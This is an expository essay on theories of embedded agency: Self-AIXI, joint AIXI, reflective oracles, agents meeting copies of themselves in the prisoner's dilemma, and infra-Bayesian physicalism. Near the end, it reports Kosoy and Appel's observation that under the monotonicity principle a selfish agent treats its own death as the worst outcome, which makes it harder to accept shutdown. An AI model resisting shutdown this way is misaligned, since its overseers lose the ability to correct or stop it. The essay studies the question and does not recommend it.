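Suppose a room has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 10 and one that gives nothing. If AIXI knows this, it values entering the room at 10. A Self-AIXI that thinks it is equally likely to press either button values entering at 5. Once inside, it compares the buttons and presses the one that gives the reward. As its self-model learns to predict this choice, the value it assigns to entering rises towards 10. The agent can therefore learn to plan far ahead even though it only compares its immediate options.

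But if the room next door always paid 6, the agent would go there instead. It might never discover its mistake unless it had learned from other decisions that it usually picks the better option. The proof that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI therefore needs extra assumptions. One is that $\zeta$ includes the agent's true policy. Catt and colleagues did not show that any suitable class of policies meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both found that reflective oracles provide such a class.

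Self-AIXI doesn't assume that it will keep choosing well whatever happens to it, which is an assumption behind the anvil problem. If its choices had become erratic whenever its battery ran low, it could learn this and plan around it. But its beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment, so percepts shift weight only between environments, and actions shift weight only between policies. If it watched an anvil crush an identical robot, it would learn something about its environment but not about its own policy.

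### Actions and percepts as one sequence

Wyeth and Hutter remove this separation in joint AIXI, which has a universal prior over the whole history. A single program must now predict the actions as well as the percepts. After the agent takes action $a_t$, hypothesis $\nu_i$ has the weight

$$w_i(\text{history},a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(\text{history},a_t)}{\xi_U(\text{history},a_t)},$$

where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over complete histories. If two hypotheses have equal weight and one gave the action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1, the odds become 9 to 1 as soon as the agent acts. AIXI would leave them even.

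Joint AIXI allows for this change when it compares actions, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.

Joint prediction also gives the agent some reason to expect to be a robot rather than a cloud of dust. A program that simulates a world containing a robot can read both the actions and the percepts from the robot. A program that reads the percepts from a dust cloud would still have to compute the actions. AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, so reading the percepts from a place where something is acting gives them no advantage.

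But joint AIXI may fail to learn even a very simple environment. Suppose that in every cycle the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's mixture contains a program that copies the action, and this program predicts every percept correctly. In joint AIXI, a program must also predict the actions. If it copies correctly but treats the actions as fair coin tosses, the probability it gives to the history halves with every action. Programs that predict the actions better can gain more weight in the mixture, even if they predict the rewards less reliably.

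An adversary can exploit this. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that there is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, yet the probability that the universal prior gives to the repetition does not converge to one. They used the prior's predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits. Wyeth and Hutter treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as rewards. For this sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's model always gives them a total probability of at least the prior weight of the copying program.

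Solomonoff normalisation fixes this failure. If a computable rule determines the bits at some positions, the probability that the normalised prior assigns to the correct bits there converges to 1, whatever bits appear at the other positions. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that normalisation lets the joint model learn every deterministic environment in its class, even if an adversary picks the actions.

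Together, the two theorems show that without normalisation, the model assigns too much probability to the sequence ending. If it were putting much weight on the opposite reward, rescaling wouldn't be enough to correct its predictions. If we interpret the missing probability as death, joint AIXI continues, at least from time to time, to assign itself a substantial chance of dying in a world that only repeats its actions back to it.

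The negative result also assumes the worst possible actions. Joint AIXI picks actions to get reward and may never produce the adversary's sequence. If it always chose 1, its history would be all ones, which the universal prior easily learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments. They considered the worst case because it is hard to prove anything useful about the agent's actions when its behaviour is incomputable and so lies outside its own hypotheses. They also doubt that normalisation is enough when the environment is random, though this is an open problem.

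A reflective oracle solves the problem of prediction in both cases. Kusum, whose mentors on the project included Wyeth, considers a predictor $\xi^O$ with a universal mixture over machines that can consult the oracle $O$. One of its hypotheses uses $\xi^O$'s own predictions for the odd bits of a sequence $\alpha$ and copies each odd bit to the next even position. This hypothesis and $\xi^O$ agree about the odd bits, so only the even bits can change the odds between them, and there the hypothesis is always right. If its weight is $2^{-c}$, dominance implies that

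$$\prod_{n}\xi^O(\alpha_{2n}\mid\alpha_{<2n})\ \ge\ 2^{-c}.$$

An infinite product of probabilities can stay above a fixed positive number only if the probabilities approach 1, so the predictor learns to expect the repetition. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction, because none of its programs can compute the universal prior's predictions, which the hypothesis requires.

Kusum extends the result to rules that give the next bit a probability, or a range of probabilities, and have nothing to say about other bits. Suppose the rule and some fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe. The expected total of the squared distances between the predictions and the permitted range is then at most

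$$\tfrac12\times100\times\ln 2\approx 35.$$

The predictor should therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence is. Kusum's theorem is about prediction and isn't stated for joint AIXI. But an environment is a rule that constrains the percepts and leaves the actions free, so a joint AIXI with a reflective oracle should learn to predict any computable environment, no matter how it chooses its actions. As usual, it would learn only the consequences of the actions it takes.

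### Similar agents as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses joint prediction to study agents that meet others like themselves. Each agent's hypotheses are "universes", which describe the agent together with everything around it.

A simplicity prior over universes favours those in which agents resemble one another. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the agent's policy and 1,000 bits to describe an environment that contains another agent with the same policy. A program for both can use the same code twice, so it might need only 1,010 bits. The paper measures this overlap by

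$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\nu$ is the environment. Here $S$ is about 990 bits. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the average overlap is always positive. Such an agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings are therefore never fully independent, as Self-AIXI's are.

This matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, so a causal agent defects even against an exact copy of itself.

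Suppose an embedded agent gives a probability of $c$ to its opponent being a copy. Otherwise it thinks the opponent's policy is unrelated to its own and will cooperate with probability $q$. Its expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2c+2q(1-c),\qquad \text{defect: } c+(1+2q)(1-c).$$

The difference is $2c-1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

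It can also discover this by playing. In the paper's example, two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round, so neither has any reason to fear retaliation. They start with a probability of $\alpha$ that the opponent is a copy. Let $m$ be the fraction of the prior over policies that belongs to policies consistent with the moves so far. The copy hypothesis has to explain one player's moves, and the other player's follow automatically. The alternative has to explain both players' moves separately, so the odds in favour of a copy are

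$$\alpha\ :\ (1-\alpha)\,m.$$

The table shows how play could develop if $\alpha$ is 0.1. The values of $m$ are invented.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | $m$ | Probability that the opponent is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.2 | 36% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.1 | 53% | Cooperate |

From then on, both agents always cooperate. But if at least a ninth of the prior is on policies that always defect against a defector, $m$ never falls below 1/9 and the agents never cooperate. The prior alone can therefore determine whether the agents end up cooperating or defecting permanently. The paper argues that a simplicity prior would make $\alpha$ large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

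If the agent's mixture contains the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own actions. In repeated games, play then approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The true universe includes the agent, so the proof again needs a set of hypotheses that contains the agent built from that set. The paper gets such a set from reflective oracles and also proves that an alternative exists, a "reflective universal inductor", which programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

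Demski and Garrabrant asked whether one of two identical robots should act as though its decision controls both. An embedded agent that is confident the two are similar will act that way, because its choice is evidence of what the other will choose. The paper gives two reasons for preferring evidential to causal decision theory: evidential decision theory makes cooperation possible, and current AI models estimate the kind of conditional probabilities it uses. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, who would object that an agent's choice can be evidence of its copy's choice without causing it.

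An agent that predicts its own actions faces the problem of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills again, because if the agent is certain to take the five, the value of taking the ten is undefined. The paper avoids this by requiring the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability, and including a hypothesis in which everything is random is enough to ensure this.

The value of the ten is then defined, but it depends on improbable hypotheses. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take the five, and that among the universes where it takes the ten, those where the bill is worthless have three times the weight of those where it is genuine. The ten is then worth an expected $2.50, so the agent takes the five and never finds out that it was wrong. Similarly, in Christiano's despair argument, the agent's best model of the world had no influence on how it compared actions.

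The link between an agent's beliefs about itself and about others also improves prediction. On average over universes, weighted by the prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that starts from the same separate probabilities for policies and environments but treats the two as independent. The linked agent may still learn more slowly in a universe where other agents are unusually different from it.

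This theory addresses what an agent should conclude from the existence of others like it. It leaves open which of them the agent is, because each universe still describes the actions and percepts of one particular agent. A program that simulates a world with many copies of the agent must also select one copy's stream of actions and percepts.

### Removing the boundary

These agents all rely on Bayesian updating, which a real agent is too small to carry out in full. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that agents that don't use Bayesian updating tend to come into conflict with their future selves.

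Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012) removes the boundary between agent and world completely. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. Nothing protects those bits, so the environment can alter the agent's memory or how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little about what an agent is, and they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence.

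Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) assumes more. Its agent has source code, a set of possible actions and access to a computer. However, the hypotheses contain no pointer.

One of their reasons for removing it is that AIXI's prior measures simplicity from the agent's point of view. "Every pixel of the camera is black" is a short description of a percept, so a program that follows ordinary physics until the pixels go black, and quite different rules afterwards, needs only a few extra bits. AIXI should therefore be rather unsure of what will happen if somebody throws a towel over its camera. In physical terms, the event is complicated to describe, and there is no reason to think it would change the laws of nature.

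Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses jointly describe the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. An agent with limited computing power is uncertain about both. The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can leave some questions without a definite probability. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The rules in Kusum's theorem, which constrain some bits and leave the rest open, are incomplete hypotheses of this kind.

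### Which programs is the universe running?

To find itself in such a hypothesis, the agent has to know which programs the physical world is running. Kosoy and Appel determine this with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. Roughly, the physical world is running a program if a different output from the program would have made the physical world different.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1. According to its hypothesis, a lamp is either red or green, with these probabilities:

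| Program's output | Lamp is red | Lamp is green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Overlap (the smaller figure) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.3, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the program does. The bridge transform therefore allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the universe is not running the program. This limit would be 1 if the two rows were identical and 0 if each output always gave its own colour.

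To handle many programs at once, the transform pairs each possible state of the world with a set of "computational universes", which are complete lists of what every program outputs. Each set contains the lists that can't be distinguished using the physical facts, so a smaller set means that more can be learned about computation from the world. The method needs hypotheses that leave some uncertainty about the outputs without giving it definite probabilities. If a hypothesis gives definite probabilities to everything, as an ordinary Bayesian one does, the result is more or less that every program is always running.

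The agent's own source code is one of these programs and takes a history of actions and observations as input. The transform therefore identifies the histories on which the universe runs the agent's code. No place in the world has a special status, and the agent doesn't have to work out which of several identical machines it is.

Two copies with exactly the same history are running the same computation, so they count once. To a selfish agent, a world where Sleeping Beauty has two identical wakings is therefore no more important than a world where she has one, and a world with a trillion exact copies is no more important than a world with one. This resembles Neal's rule, under which a world keeps its full weight as long as somebody in it has your memories.

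Kosoy and Appel also restrict which histories the agent's choices can affect. A history counts only if the universe also ran the agent's code at every earlier stage in that history. If somebody creates a copy with invented memories, the agent doesn't have to choose on that copy's behalf. They argue that without this restriction the agent couldn't learn anything, because learning requires it to trust its memory.

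Kosoy and Appel also define the agent's goals in terms of computations. If the agent wanted diamonds and its physics described only quantum fields, it would need a rule for finding diamonds among the fields. Simulators could exploit that rule much as they exploit a pointer. Their agent would instead value the running of the computations that define what a diamond is. Kosoy and Appel claim that malign simulators lose the advantage they had over AIXI because this agent uses neither pointers nor such a rule, though Christiano has doubts about this.

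Much of the theory is unfinished. The 2021 version covers only finite sets of states and a finite number of steps. Kosoy and Appel had not proved that their agents learn faster or more reliably than AIXI, and there is no obvious way to define an ideal agent corresponding to AIXI. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but still considered the theory her best guess about how an agent should model a world that includes itself.

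### The monotonicity problem

The theory also restricts the preferences its agents can have. The bridge transform can establish that the universe is running a computation, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might always reveal more computations. Every hypothesis therefore allows for unnoticed computations, and the agent plans for the worst case.

Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 0 to an empty world and a loss of 10 to a world where someone is suffering. It can't rule out unnoticed suffering in the apparently empty world, so it assigns a loss of 10 there as well and has no reason to prefer that world. In general, the agent must behave as though running more computations never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

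Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that cares only about its own experiences and can see a red room, a green room, both or neither. The agent must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome and seeing both as the best, even if one room is horrible. For a selfish agent, death is therefore always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down.

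Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the principle doesn't fit human preferences. Kosoy and Appel preferred the explanation that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, that apparent preferences for death might reflect a belief that death isn't the end, and that people should accept the principle.

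They knew they could remove it with a simple change, keeping only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the physics allows. But the agent's conclusions could then conflict with those it would reach from a more detailed description of the same world, and they expected this to interfere with learning. A later, non-monotonic version of the theory gives up the principle, so an agent can prefer that some computations not be run.
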